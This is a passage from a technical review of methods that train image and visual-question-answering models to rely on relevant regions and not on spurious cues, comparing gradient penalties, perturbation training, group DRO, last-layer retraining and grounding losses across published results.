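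The input-gradient penalty lowered the score to 0.46, but memory limits had kept the team from tuning it properly. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* found almost no difference between the methods on a later version of the collection. Accuracy on images without patches was 88.4% with ordinary training, 88.1% with the gradient penalty and 87.9% with contextual decomposition.

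Small gains are not surprising here. Treating a patch as a sign of a harmless lesion is dangerous when a cancer has a patch beside it, and Rieger and colleagues' collection contained no such images. In that collection, the shortcut gives the right answer on every image with a patch and has no effect on the rest. These tests therefore could not show most of the benefit of removing the shortcut, if there was one.

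The target can also be greater than zero. In a model that predicted whether defendants would reoffend, Rieger and colleagues encouraged greater use of race and its interactions with other features. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the share wrongly classed as high-risk fell from 47% to 39% for Black defendants and from 22% to 20% for white defendants. Hiding race from the model gave 44% and 23%. The team suggest that the model needed race to account for differences between the groups, such as age. An annotator who marked race as irrelevant, as many people would, might have produced a less fair model.

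### Correcting a model during training

All of these methods need someone to suspect a particular cue. *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) suggests finding cues by showing a person the model's explanations as it learns. The model picks an example and displays its answer with the parts of the input that seemed to influence it. The person corrects the answer if it is wrong, or marks the irrelevant parts if the answer is right but the explanation is wrong. Training continues with the correction, and the cycle repeats.

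The correction can be a gradient penalty or new training examples that keep the label but randomize the irrelevant part. On a clothing version of Decoy MNIST, test accuracy was 48% with ordinary training and 85% with either kind of correction. In this test, a program replaced the human annotator and correctly identified every irrelevant part.

The more informative test involved a real problem that Schramowski and colleagues had not planted. They photographed discs of sugar beet leaf, some infected with a fungus, at many wavelengths of light. A network separated healthy from infected leaves with 99% accuracy, which seemed too high for such a difficult task. Heat maps showed that it recognised infected samples by the agar gel under the leaf, and the gel did reflect light differently in the two groups.

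A plant biologist looked at the heat maps and decided that the background was never a valid reason, so the team marked everything outside the leaf as irrelevant. They applied the penalty to heat maps from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to weight the features in a network's last convolutional layer. Afterwards, the heat maps highlighted leaf tissue, and often the disease spots themselves. Accuracy on ordinary test images fell to 95%. With normal colour photographs, the team could not make the network ignore the background completely.

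The researchers had no test images free of the problem, so they replaced the background with an average colour. With one choice of colour, the uncorrected network scored 81% and the corrected network scored 87%. With another, the uncorrected network fell to chance, 50%, while the corrected network scored 82%. This is better evidence than Decoy MNIST that human reasons can help, since an expert recognised a cue that the experimenters had not designed. But she made only one decision, after one round of training, and the test used artificial backgrounds rather than images from a different laboratory.

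A second experiment shows how hard it can be to judge a correction. Many horse pictures in a standard photo collection carry a source tag in one corner, and a network had learned to use it. After the penalty, the heat maps no longer highlighted the tag, but test accuracy fell from 78% to 73%. The test photographs carried tags too, so some of the drop may come from losing a useful shortcut and some from damage to the rest of the model.

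### Methods that use fewer human reasons

Marking images is slow, and much recent work tries to avoid it. Some methods, such as *CAMAL* (2026), still compare explanations with outlines of the relevant objects. *CAMAL* reports that the main benefit was better attention maps, with more modest accuracy gains that depended on the task.

Other methods require people to supply only words. *Vision-Language Guided Evidence Alignment for Robust Classification* (Yang, 2026), an honours thesis, used a model trained on images and text to locate whatever matched a prompt such as "bird", then trained a classifier so that its heat maps matched those regions. One test used pictures of land and water birds in which the background matched the type of bird in every training image. Worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the classifier handles worst, was 40% after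 ordinary training and 85% with the new method.

Yang also compared the method with an older one that uses language to find regions too, but penalizes input gradients. The older method reached 57%. Combining its gradient penalty with Yang's regions reached only 41%, while Yang's training procedure reached 73% to 76% with the older method's regions. How the training used the regions mattered more than their quality. Timing also mattered, as worst-group accuracy was only 63% when the matching began immediately, without an initial period of ordinary training.

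In *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026) ask people to name the spurious feature and label it in every training image, for example by recording whether a bird is over land or water. One network learns to predict the bird and another the background, and the loss penalizes overlap between their Grad-CAM heat maps. People specify that the background should not count, but they don't have to mark where it is because the second network locates it.

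| Test | Best eX2L version | GroupDRO | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and water birds | 87.5% | 86.0% | 23.7% |
| Dog breeds, easy version | 88.1% | 90.3% | 84.1% |
| Dog breeds, hard version | 66.3% | 54.4% | 54.9% |
| Hair colour in celebrity photographs | 84.1% | 84.1% | 39.6% |

The table gives worst-group accuracy. GroupDRO is an established method that concentrates training on the group with the highest loss and uses no explanations. It is a fairer comparison for eX2L than ordinary training is, because it needs the same labels as eX2L and both methods drew training examples evenly from every group, while ordinary training did not. eX2L had a clear advantage over GroupDRO only on the hard version of the dog test. Even there, the result varied by about 9 percentage points between three runs, and other ways of measuring the overlap gave results from 38% to 64%.

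The heat-map penalty was evidently not enough without even sampling. In early trials on the bird pictures, one version of eX2L had a worst-group validation accuracy of 86% with even sampling and 18% without it. Medina and colleagues also found that the strictest measure of overlap worked less well on hair colour, where the label and the spurious feature, gender, depend on some of the same parts of the picture. Rieger and colleagues had the same difficulty with coloured digits.

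*From Attribution to Action* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes ALIGN, a method that uses no human-provided reasons. A second network, the masker, learns to select a small, smooth region of each image. That region should make the classifier confident of the right answer, while the rest of the image should not. The classifier learns to make its Grad-CAM map match the region, and the two networks take turns training.

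Nothing in this scheme identifies the object. If the classifier recognises water birds by the water, a mask that selects the water satisfies the masker's main objective. The preference for small regions may favour objects over backgrounds, but this assumes that objects usually take up less of a photograph than backgrounds do. The classifier also trains alone at first, so it can learn a shortcut before the masker starts.

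Hong and colleagues trained ALIGN on one source of images at a time and tested it on the others. Across four general photo collections, it beat ordinary training in 8 of 12 pairings of training and test source, with an average accuracy of 65.9% compared with 64.6%. Across wildlife photographs from four camera locations, it beat ordinary training in 6 of 12 pairings, averaging 31.8% compared with 31.1%, and was the best of the five methods in only one. Hong and colleagues describe ALIGN as consistently better than its competitors, which is too strong for the wildlife results.

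The choice of explanation method can also produce differences this large. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) replaced Grad-CAM with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, and kept the rest of its training method the same. OOD accuracy on three of the same photo collections rose by 2.4, 3.6 and 5.5 percentage points.

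## Perturbing irrelevant regions and rebalancing the data

An explanation penalty depends on how well the explanation method describes the model. Two other approaches avoid this dependence. One changes the parts of an image that a person has marked as irrelevant and trains the model to keep its answer the same. The other gives more weight to training examples that contradict the spurious cue, which requires some such examples but no marked regions.

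### Training on the worst change

Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, start from the same kind of mask as Ross and colleagues, in which a 1 marks an irrelevant pixel. They treat the mask as a list of the pixels that may change, and train a network to minimize

Σₙ [ ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ) + α · max ℓ(f(xₙ + ε ⊙ mₙ), yₙ) ]

where the maximum runs over all changes ε that alter no pixel by more than κ. Here ℓ is the ordinary loss, f(xₙ) is the network's output for image n, yₙ is the right answer and mₙ is the mask. The symbol ⊙ stands for pixel-by-pixel multiplication, which cancels any change outside the marked region. The constant α sets how much the second term counts. To keep that term small, the network has to give the right answer even after the most harmful change to the marked region.

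Finding the most harmful change exactly is impractical for a deep network, so Heo and colleagues tried three approximations:

- Avg-Ex adds random noise to the marked pixels several times and averages the loss. This is simple, but random noise is rarely the most harmful change.
- PGD-Ex searches for a harmful change. It computes which small changes to the marked pixels would raise the loss fastest, makes them, and trims any that exceed κ. After seven such steps, the network trains on the altered image. The search can miss the worst change.
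- IBP-Ex gives each marked pixel a range, from κ below its value to κ above, and works out layer by layer what range of outputs could result. It then combines the lowest possible score for the right answer with the highest possible scores for the wrong ones, and trains on that combination. No permitted change can do more harm than this, but the method scales badly, and Heo and colleagues recommend it only for small networks.

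### What a gradient penalty can miss

Heo and colleagues' objection to gradient penalties is that they control the model only in the immediate neighbourhood of the training examples. A one-line function shows the problem. Suppose a spurious feature s equals 0 in every training example of one class and 1 in every example of the other, and the model's score is

f(s) = 3s² − 2s³

The score is 0 for one class and 1 for the other, so the model classifies every training example correctly using the spurious feature alone. But the derivative, 6s − 6s², is zero at s = 0 and s = 1, so the gradient penalty is zero too. Changing s from 0 to 1 would flip the answer and expose the shortcut, but changing it from 0 to 0.25 would only raise the score to 0.16, too little to change the answer. Perturbation therefore works here only if κ is large enough to cover most of the gap between the classes.

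A curve that is flat at both ends and rises in between has to bend. Strong weight decay can make a model too smooth to bend that much, so that a penalty at the training points also constrains the model between them. But the smoothing also applies to the core features and can keep the model from fitting them well.

Heo and colleagues prove a version of this argument for Gaussian process regression, a method that makes assumptions about smoothness explicit. If the gradient for the irrelevant feature is zero at every training point, a change in that feature can still alter the output, by an amount whose lower bound shrinks only as the functions become smoother. For training on perturbed inputs they prove an upper bound instead:

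|f(x + δ) − f(x)| ≤ 2 · C · r · d · F

Here, δ is a change to the irrelevant feature, r measures how quickly the functions can vary, d is the largest distance along that feature from any input to a training point, and F is the largest output. C is the largest distance along the feature from any input to one on which training achieved a low loss. Perturbations that cover the whole range bring C close to zero, so the bound can be tight without extra smoothing. The argument assumes one smoothness setting applies to every input. Separate settings would solve the problem, but Heo and colleagues point out that deep networks do not have them.

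They also trained a small network on data with two features, one of them irrelevant. With a gradient penalty, the boundary between the classes did not depend on the irrelevant feature at the training points but curved elsewhere. Strong weight decay straightened it, while IBP-Ex produced an almost straight boundary without weight decay.

Perturbation has its own weakness when many inputs are irrelevant. Heo and colleagues consider a linear model with D irrelevant inputs that all equal the answer, and one relevant input that equals the answer plus noise with variance 1/K. If training adds random noise with variance 1 to the irrelevant inputs, the relevant input gets a weight of K/(D + K). With K = 10, this weight is 0.91 for one irrelevant input but 0.01 for a thousand, because the noise averages out across the irrelevant inputs and the model can still recover the answer from them. Since an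 irrelevant image region can contain thousands of pixels, Heo and colleagues also tried combining perturbation with a gradient penalty.

### Results with human masks

Their main measure is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any of several groups of test examples, because average accuracy can hide failures on small groups. The table gives results for three datasets. The digits come from a harder version of Decoy MNIST, in which half of each picture is a decoy that indicates the label. The leaves come from Schramowski and colleagues' study of sugar beet, and their background is replaced by an average colour in testing. The skin lesions come from the collection with colourful patches.

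| Training method | Digits | Leaves | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
| Avg-Ex | 19.5% | 64.5% | 55.2% |
| PGD-Ex | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| IBP-Ex | 47.6% | 73.8% | 64.2% |
| PGD-Ex with gradient penalty | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% |
| IBP-Ex with gradient penalty | 95.0% | 80.1% | 65.2% |

Random noise did worse than the gradient penalty on all three datasets, while the two stronger methods did better. Their lead on skin lesions is uncertain because the gradient penalty's result had a standard deviation of 7.4 percentage points over three runs. For digits and leaves, the groups were the classes, so those columns show the lowest per-class accuracy.

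The combined methods' large gain on digits fits the theory. Heo and colleagues measured how sensitive two of the trained networks were to each half of the picture. The gradient penalty almost eliminated sensitivity to the decoy but also made the network much less sensitive to the digit. IBP-Ex kept the network sensitive to the digit but left some sensitivity to the decoy. In the combination, each method made up for the other's weakness. The extra accuracy takes more computation. On skin lesions, the gradient penalty took 2.3 times as long as ordinary training, IBP-Ex 2.2 times, PGD-Ex 4.9 times, and PGD-Ex with the gradient penalty 7 times.

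PGD-Ex and IBP-Ex improved worst-group accuracy, but both networks still seem to have used the patches as evidence that a lesion was harmless. When Heo and colleagues replaced the patches on benign images with an average colour, accuracy on those images fell from 99% to 62% for PGD-Ex and from 99% to 82% for IBP-Ex. These figures varied by about 17 points between runs, and the replaced areas may have lowered accuracy themselves because they looked unnatural.

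### Group labels and Waterbirds

Worst-group accuracy is most useful when each group pairs one answer with one value of the spurious feature. The standard example is Waterbirds, the set of bird pictures used in the earlier comparisons. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made it by combining photographs of birds with separate photographs of land and water (*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, 2019).

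| Group | Training images |
|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 |

The background matches the bird in 95% of these images. A model that looked only at the background would be right 95% of the time on similar data and wrong on every image in the two small groups.

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all images, of which waterbirds on land make up about 1%. Sagawa and colleagues instead used group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which minimizes the average loss of whichever group has the highest:

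minimize over θ: max over g of E[ ℓ(θ; x, y) | group g ]

where θ stands for the network's weights. The largest group loss is also the largest average loss that any mixture of the groups could have. A model with a low value is therefore protected against any shift that only changes how common the groups are.

The algorithm gives each group a weight. At each step it draws an example, raises the weight of that example's group by an amount that grows with the loss, and rescales all the weights to add up to 1. It then updates the network in proportion to the group's weight. Training requires a group label for every image, but the finished model can be used on new images without group labels.

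Group DRO did not reliably help on its own. A large network can memorize its training images, which brings the loss close to zero in every group, including the worst. On the hair-colour task with celebrity photographs, ordinary training and group DRO both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% on test images. Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO also needed strong weight decay or early stopping, so that the network could not fit every training image and had to trade accuracy on some groups for accuracy on others. With strong weight decay, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 84.6% for group DRO but 21.3% for ordinary training, which sacrificed accuracy on the small groups.

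After further tuning, group DRO reached 91.4% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, compared with 63.7% for ordinary training, while average accuracy fell from 97.0% to 93.5%. Sampling equally from every group reached 88.0%, so most of the gain came from rebalancing. In language inference, the spurious feature was negation words. Equal sampling reached 64.8% there, slightly below ordinary training's 66.4%, while group DRO reached 77.7%.

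### Retraining the last layer

Group DRO retrains the entire network, which would make sense if ordinary training had failed to learn what birds look like. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) checked whether it had by training networks on versions of Waterbirds with different correlations between bird and background, then testing them on ordinary Waterbirds images and on birds against plain grey.

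| Background matches bird in training | Worst group, ordinary images | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

The network trained only on birds against their usual backgrounds recognised birds on a grey background almost as well as the network trained on balanced data. It had learned the core features, but the background determined its predictions when the two conflicted.

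Kirichenko and colleagues therefore retrained only the last layer, which combines the features that earlier layers extract. Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), trains a network normally, then replaces its last layer with a new one trained on a small set with equal numbers from every group. This amounts to logistic regression on fixed features, much like the earlier example with two cues, where the best weights were 1.39 for the core cue and 2.94 for the spurious cue. In a balanced set the spurious cue is right half the time, so its best weight falls to ln(0.50/0.50) = 0, while the core cue's weight stays at 1.39.

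DFR's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 92.9%, compared with 91.4% for group DRO and 74.9% for ordinary training. DFR scored close to group DRO on hair colour (88.3% and 88.9%) but lower on language inference (74.7% and 77.7%). DFR used group labels only for the validation data.

If a network has already learned to recognise birds, a human-provided mask around the bird only has to change how much weight the network gives the bird relative to the background. A small set of balanced examples can do that too.

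The networks were trained on ImageNet before Waterbirds, and much of their ability to recognize birds may have come from ImageNet. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on pictures with a simple digit in the top half and a harder object in the bottom half. When the digit predicted the label 95% or 99% of the time, a network given a new last layer could identify the object almost as well as one trained on the objects alone. When the digit always predicted the label, this still worked for harder digits and clothing but much less well for cars and trucks.

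Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, reports a clearer failure of last-layer retraining. A network was trained from scratch to tell cats from dogs in images with four planted cues, each agreeing with the label 95% of the time. Retraining only its last layer on images with the cues randomized gave a worst-group accuracy of 19%, while retraining the whole network gave 71%. Alavi concludes that the original network had never learned the difference between cats and dogs. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, report that DFR can raise worst-group accuracy and still leave a model susceptible to spurious correlations.

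Retraining only the last layer of an ImageNet network partly reduced its reliance on texture. After Kirichenko and colleagues retrained that layer on the repainted photographs from the work on texture and shape, the network classified images by shape rather than texture 34% of the time, up from 21%. A network trained entirely on those photographs did so 81% of the time.

### Whether explanations add to group labels

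Recent comparisons suggest that explanations add little once enough examples that contradict the spurious cue have group labels. Explanation-based methods have a larger advantage when such examples are rare, and knowing which region is irrelevant is most useful when there are none.

*A²* (2026) gives the most direct evidence for the case with plenty of labels. It combined DFR with cropping each image to the area that received most of a model's attention. On Waterbirds, this changed a small network's worst-group accuracy from 90.4% to 91.0%, which is within the variation between runs. Using DFR with a network about fourteen times larger gave 97.1%, so better features helped far more than guidance about where to look. However, accurate human masks might have helped more than crops based on a model's attention. Waterbirds is also an easy test of cropping, because keeping the centre of each image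 works well.

Methods that rely on group labels have nothing to rebalance when the data contains no contradicting examples. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) trained models on Waterbirds with and without the two small groups. Removing those groups lowered DFR's worst-group accuracy from 90.7% to 15.1% and group DRO's from 82.2% to 27.6%. Without them, automatically swapping the backgrounds beat the next-best method by 13.1 percentage points. The networks probably still learned to recognise birds, as in Kirichenko and colleagues' experiment, but no training example had a misleading background.

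Alavi's results show that background swaps can beat methods that use group labels, even when examples that contradict the spurious correlation are available. On Waterbirds, swapping backgrounds gave a worst-group accuracy of 94.0%, compared with 92.2% for DFR and 86.3% for group DRO. On UrbanCars, where both the background and a nearby object are spurious, exact edits gave 94.1%, compared with 86.9% for DFR and 80.5% for group DRO. These edits require realistic replacements as well as a mask, and here the replacements came from the same benchmark as the test images. When an image-editing model made the changes instead, accuracy fell to 80.0% on Waterbirds and 72.0% on UrbanCars, below both methods that use group labels. Many of the model's edits had failed to change the background.

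Incomplete or inaccurate edits can also do harm. Alavi added a watermark to Waterbirds as a second spurious feature. Training on images with only the background swapped raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but lowered accuracy on images where only the watermark was misleading from 97.3% to 93.5%, because the background no longer helped counteract the watermark. When 5% of the edits also replaced the bird but kept the old label, worst-group accuracy fell to 63.4%, lower than with no edits. A human-drawn mask that covered part of the bird could cause a similar problem.

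The strongest evidence for using explanations when contradicting examples are rare comes from Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. They compared five ways of correcting a trained network on nine datasets, eight of which had 800 training images and only 8 in each small group. Worst-group accuracy averaged over the nine datasets was 22% before correction, 36% with DFR, 48% with group DRO and 61% with RR-ClArC. RR-ClArC finds the direction in a network's internal features that corresponds to the spurious cue and penalizes sensitivity to it, using a gradient penalty on a concept instead of on pixels.

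RR-ClArC used the same group labels as DFR and group DRO, so its advantage came from using those labels better, not from additional human reasons. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) had the best average, at 63%. It alters images until the network changes its answer, and a teacher then judges whether the right answer has changed. If it has not, CFKD adds the altered image to the training data with its original label. CFKD needs no group labels, but its teacher in these tests was a network trained on balanced data, which gave CFKD information that the other methods lacked.

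The conditions also put DFR at a disadvantage. It had to reuse training images, usually only 32, and the network already classified most of them perfectly, which left almost no loss to learn from. DFR had the highest worst-group accuracy on the one dataset with more examples, a set of ovarian follicle images with 93 training images in the smallest group. It scored 70.8%, while the other four methods all scored 66.7%. That test set contained only about 150 images, so one or two of them could account for the difference.

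## Whether image models gain from looking at the right regions

Visual question answering (VQA) became a common test of right-for-the-right-reasons training because models can often answer correctly without using the image. A VQA model receives an image and a question, such as "What colour is the dog?", and usually picks from a fixed list of answers. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017) describes models that overwhelmingly answered "2" to questions beginning "how many" and "white" to questions about colour.

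Ordinary tests don't reveal this habit because the answers that are common in training are also common in the test. Agrawal and colleagues therefore rearranged an existing dataset to make VQA-CP, where CP stands for "changing priors". A prior is how common each answer is for a given type of question. They grouped questions by opening words and answer, then put each group entirely in either the training set or the test set. In one version, the most common answer to "What sport" questions was "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test. Both sets had the same kind of photographs, and almost every word in the test questions also appeared in training.

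The tested models did much worse after this change. On the second version of VQA-CP, which most later work uses, accuracy fell from 59.7% to 36.3% for the model that won the 2016 VQA Challenge, and from 43.0% to 16.0% for a model that saw only the questions.

### Training models to rely on marked regions

Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, used records of where people had looked. Earlier researchers had given people blurred images and let them sharpen parts until they could answer a question. These records covered about 6% of the dataset. The model, UpDn, uses an object detector to divide each image into regions. HINT scores each region's importance to people, and measures the model's sensitivity to the region by how fast the correct answer's score changes with the region's features. The two scales are not comparable, so HINT compares only the order of the regions.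 Its loss is

L = Σ |αᵣ − αₛ| + λ · L_task

where αᵣ and αₛ are the model's sensitivities to regions r and s, the sum covers every pair that the model ranks in the opposite order from people, and L_task is the usual loss. Unlike the input-gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues, HINT can raise sensitivity to relevant regions as well as lower it elsewhere.

HINT raised UpDn's accuracy on VQA-CP from 39.5% to 46.7%. Applying the same ranking loss to the model's attention weights, which control how much each region contributes to the combined image features, gave 39.4%. Selvaraju and colleagues explain that later layers can ignore those features and answer from the question alone. They also hid regions one at a time and ranked them by the effect on the answer's score. This ranking had a correlation of 0.48 with the gradient ranking and 0.10 with the attention ranking. They concluded that HINT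 produced a model that was right for the right reasons.

Wu and Mooney (2019), in *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering*, noticed that a model can focus on the right object and still give the wrong answer. When asked what a man was eating, the UpDn model focused on his banana but answered "hot dog", a more common answer in the training data. Their method, SCR, first strengthens the correct answer's sensitivity to a likely relevant object. It then penalizes sensitivity to the same object in up to five wrong answers that the model scores higher than the correct one.

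SCR reached 49.5% when the relevant objects came from people's written explanations, 49.1% when they came from records of where people had looked, and 48.5% when a program picked out objects named in the question or answer. Human explanations therefore added at most one percentage point.

### Replacing the human regions with random ones

In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) tested whether the choice of regions mattered. They trained HINT and SCR with three sets of scores: the human importance scores, the same scores reversed so that irrelevant regions ranked highest, and random scores. The table gives averages over five runs on VQA-CP.

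| Training method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Yes/no test questions | Other test questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn alone | 84.0% | 40.1% | 41.1% | 47.2% |
| HINT, human regions | 73.9% | 48.2% | 65.2% | 47.5% |
| HINT, irrelevant regions | 71.2% | 48.0% | 67.2% | 47.1% |
| HINT, random regions | 72.0% | 48.1% | 66.9% | 46.9% |
| SCR, human regions | 75.9% | 49.1% | 70.3% | 48.0% |
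| SCR, irrelevant regions | 75.7% | 49.2% | 73.4% | 46.4% |
| SCR, random regions | 70.0% | 49.1% | 74.7% | 45.1% |
| Penalty without regions | 78.0% | 48.9% | 69.8% | 47.8% |

The last column leaves out questions about numbers. Human regions gave no statistically significant advantage over irrelevant or random ones. Drawing new random scores on every pass through the data worked as well, so the model did not have to focus on the same regions each time.

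The penalty in the last row pushes the model's scores for all answers, including the correct one, towards zero on a random 1% of the training questions. It uses no information about regions and teaches the model nothing about images, yet it raised accuracy by 8.8 percentage points.

The human regions had a small effect on what the model relied on. The rank correlation between the model's sensitivities and the human scores was 0.01 for UpDn, 0.05 for HINT with random regions and 0.10 for HINT with human regions. Shrestha and colleagues called a correct answer properly grounded if the region that influenced it most was among the three most relevant to people. Only 29.76% of HINT's correct answers and 19.78% of SCR's met this standard, even after training with human regions. The experiment therefore shows that human regions did not produce the gains in accuracy, but it does not show whether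 a model that really relied on those regions would do better.

### How forgetting common answers raises the score

Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gains to regularization, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. Almost all the improvement came from yes/no questions. "No" was the more common answer in training and "yes" in the test, so any training that made the model answer "no" less often would raise test accuracy. Accuracy on number questions, which often require finding and counting objects, stayed between 11% and 14%. On the original dataset, where the common answers are the same in training and test, HINT and SCR both lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%.

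This effect can be large. Suppose "no" is correct for 80% of yes/no questions in training but only 20% in the test. Suppose also that the evidence the model can extract from the image points to the right answer 70% of the time, whichever answer is right. In log-odds, the prior learned in training contributes ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39 towards "no", while the image contributes ln(0.70/0.30) = 0.85 towards one answer or the other. The prior always outweighs the image evidence, so the model answers "no" every time and scores 80% in training and 20% in the test.

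If further training erases the prior, the model follows the image and scores 70% on both sets. Its test accuracy rises by 50 percentage points, although it gives the image evidence the same weight as before. A model that reversed the prior and always answered "yes" would score 80% on the test without using the image.

Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, found that the training and test priors in VQA-CP are roughly inverted. They wrote simple programs to exploit this, including one that ignored the image and drew random answers, favouring those that were rare in training for that type of question. On some types of question, simple methods like these beat the best published results.

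Teney and colleagues also criticized how researchers used the benchmark. VQA-CP has no official validation set, so most researchers chose their settings and stopping points by test accuracy. They checked ordinary accuracy by retraining on the original dataset, whose answers are more balanced. Retraining could hide the harm that a method did to a model trained on VQA-CP.

When training stops may also matter for Shrestha and colleagues' penalty. They also applied it to the whole training set, which gave 48.2%. A model that fitted the combined loss perfectly would reduce all its scores by the same factor, without changing its top answer. The gain must therefore come from how training proceeds before that point, or from the model's inability to fit the loss perfectly.

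### A method that needs the right regions

Ying and colleagues' method, VisFIS, was the one whose gains disappeared with random annotations. Its loss has five terms:

L = λ₁L_task + λ₂L_suff + λ₃L_unc + λ₄L_align + λ₅L_inv

- L_task is the usual loss on the full image.
- L_suff trains the model to answer correctly when it sees only the important regions.
- L_unc trains it to give every answer the same probability when it sees only unimportant regions.
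- L_align rewards similarity between the model's sensitivities and the human importance scores.
- L_inv penalizes sensitivity to unimportant regions.

The sufficiency and uncertainty terms, which HINT and SCR lack, change the input and train the model's answer directly, so they work even if the attribution method describes the model badly.

Ying and colleagues also used a milder shift than VQA-CP's. They put 80% of each group of questions on one side of the split and 20% on the other, so no common answer disappeared. They chose settings using in-distribution data and tested the same trained model on in-distribution and OOD questions. The table gives OOD accuracy for UpDn.

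| Training method | Artificial scenes | GQA photographs | VQA-HAT photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 36.8% | 31.8% | 28.8% |
| Randomly hidden regions | 39.1% | 31.7% | 29.3% |
| HINT | 38.0% | 32.0% | 27.4% |
| SCR | 37.3% | 31.6% | 28.3% |
| VisFIS | 43.8% | 34.9% | 31.2% |
| VisFIS, random annotations | 33.3% | 29.9% | 27.5% |

On the artificial scenes, VisFIS beat the best method without annotations by 4.7 percentage points. In-distribution accuracy also rose by 1.1 points, whereas it should have fallen if the model were forgetting useful priors. Random annotations made the model worse than ordinary training, so comparing VisFIS with a model trained on them would exaggerate the benefit of correct annotations. Randomly hiding regions is a fairer baseline because it trains the model on incomplete images without teaching it anything false.

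The largest gain came from computer-generated scenes with exact masks. On VQA-HAT, whose annotations record where people looked, the gain was 1.9 points over randomly hidden regions. On the computer-generated scenes, a stronger model, LXMERT, gained only 1.1 points over ordinary training. This is good evidence that correct regions can help, but the benefit varied a lot with the data and the model.

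VisFIS did not make the model's explanations more plausible overall. On the artificial scenes, their rank correlation with the correct regions fell from 0.29 to 0.23. Adding only the alignment term to the usual loss raised the correlation to 0.37, but OOD accuracy was 41.6%, lower than with VisFIS.

Ying and colleagues found that plausible explanations were associated with accuracy only when the explanations were also faithful. Among the most faithful explanations, the estimated chance of a correct answer rose from about 12.5% for the least plausible to about 90% for the most plausible. This fits the idea that models answer correctly when they use the right regions, but easy questions could also produce both correct answers and plausible explanations.

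The three right-reason scores, for sufficiency, invariance and uncertainty, did not help predict OOD accuracy once in-distribution accuracy was known. Their own correlations with OOD accuracy were only 0.33, 0.16 and 0.02. One possible reason is that a model can improve some of these scores just by adapting to missing regions. Training with randomly hidden regions raised the sufficiency score from 48.8% to 73.6%, close to VisFIS's 76.7%, and gave a slightly higher invariance score than VisFIS. The two methods therefore scored similarly on sufficiency and invariance even though their OOD accuracies differed by 4.7 percentage points, although VisFIS did better on uncertainty.

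*Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Rahman, Rahman et al., 2026) reports a more positive result for video and navigation tasks. The study measured the share of claims in a model's written reasoning that the visual input supported. Across eight models and three benchmarks, this share correlated at 0.83 with how well the models kept their accuracy on OOD data. But the models ranged from one with 151 million parameters to GPT-4o, and the more accurate ones also lost less accuracy. On the video questions, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.98 between in-distribution accuracy and how well the models kept their accuracy, so better-supported reasoning may simply accompany greater general ability.

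### Better predictions without better maps

Chest X-rays provide a test outside VQA. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) trained networks to detect enlarged hearts using images from two collections. In training, 90% of the patients with the condition came from one collection, and in the test 90% came from the other. In a second task, detecting pneumonia, the spurious feature was whether the X-rays passed through the patient from front to back or back to front.

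The team compared several ways of using masks:

- Shuffled background trains only on images in which the pixels outside the mask are in random order.
- ActDiff makes the network's internal features similar for the original image and a copy with a shuffled background.
- The adversarial method trains a second network to tell those two sets of features apart, and trains the first network to prevent it.
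- GradMask penalizes gradients outside the mask, as Ross and colleagues' method does, but uses the difference between the scores for the two classes.

The table gives AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random ill patient above a random healthy one, which is 0.5 for guessing. "Overlap" compares the mask with the parts of the image that changed the output most when the team hid them. It is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover together.

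| Training method | Heart AUC | Heart overlap | Pneumonia AUC | Pneumonia overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Shuffled background | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.04 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| Ross and colleagues' penalty | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.08 |

Viviano and colleagues found no reliable relationship between better attribution maps and better OOD predictions in the X-rays. Shuffling the background gave the best heart predictions but slightly reduced the overlap, and ActDiff gave the best pneumonia predictions while halving it. The relationship was clear in artificial images where the researchers had planted a spurious box in one corner, so success with planted cues may be weak evidence that a method will work on medical images.

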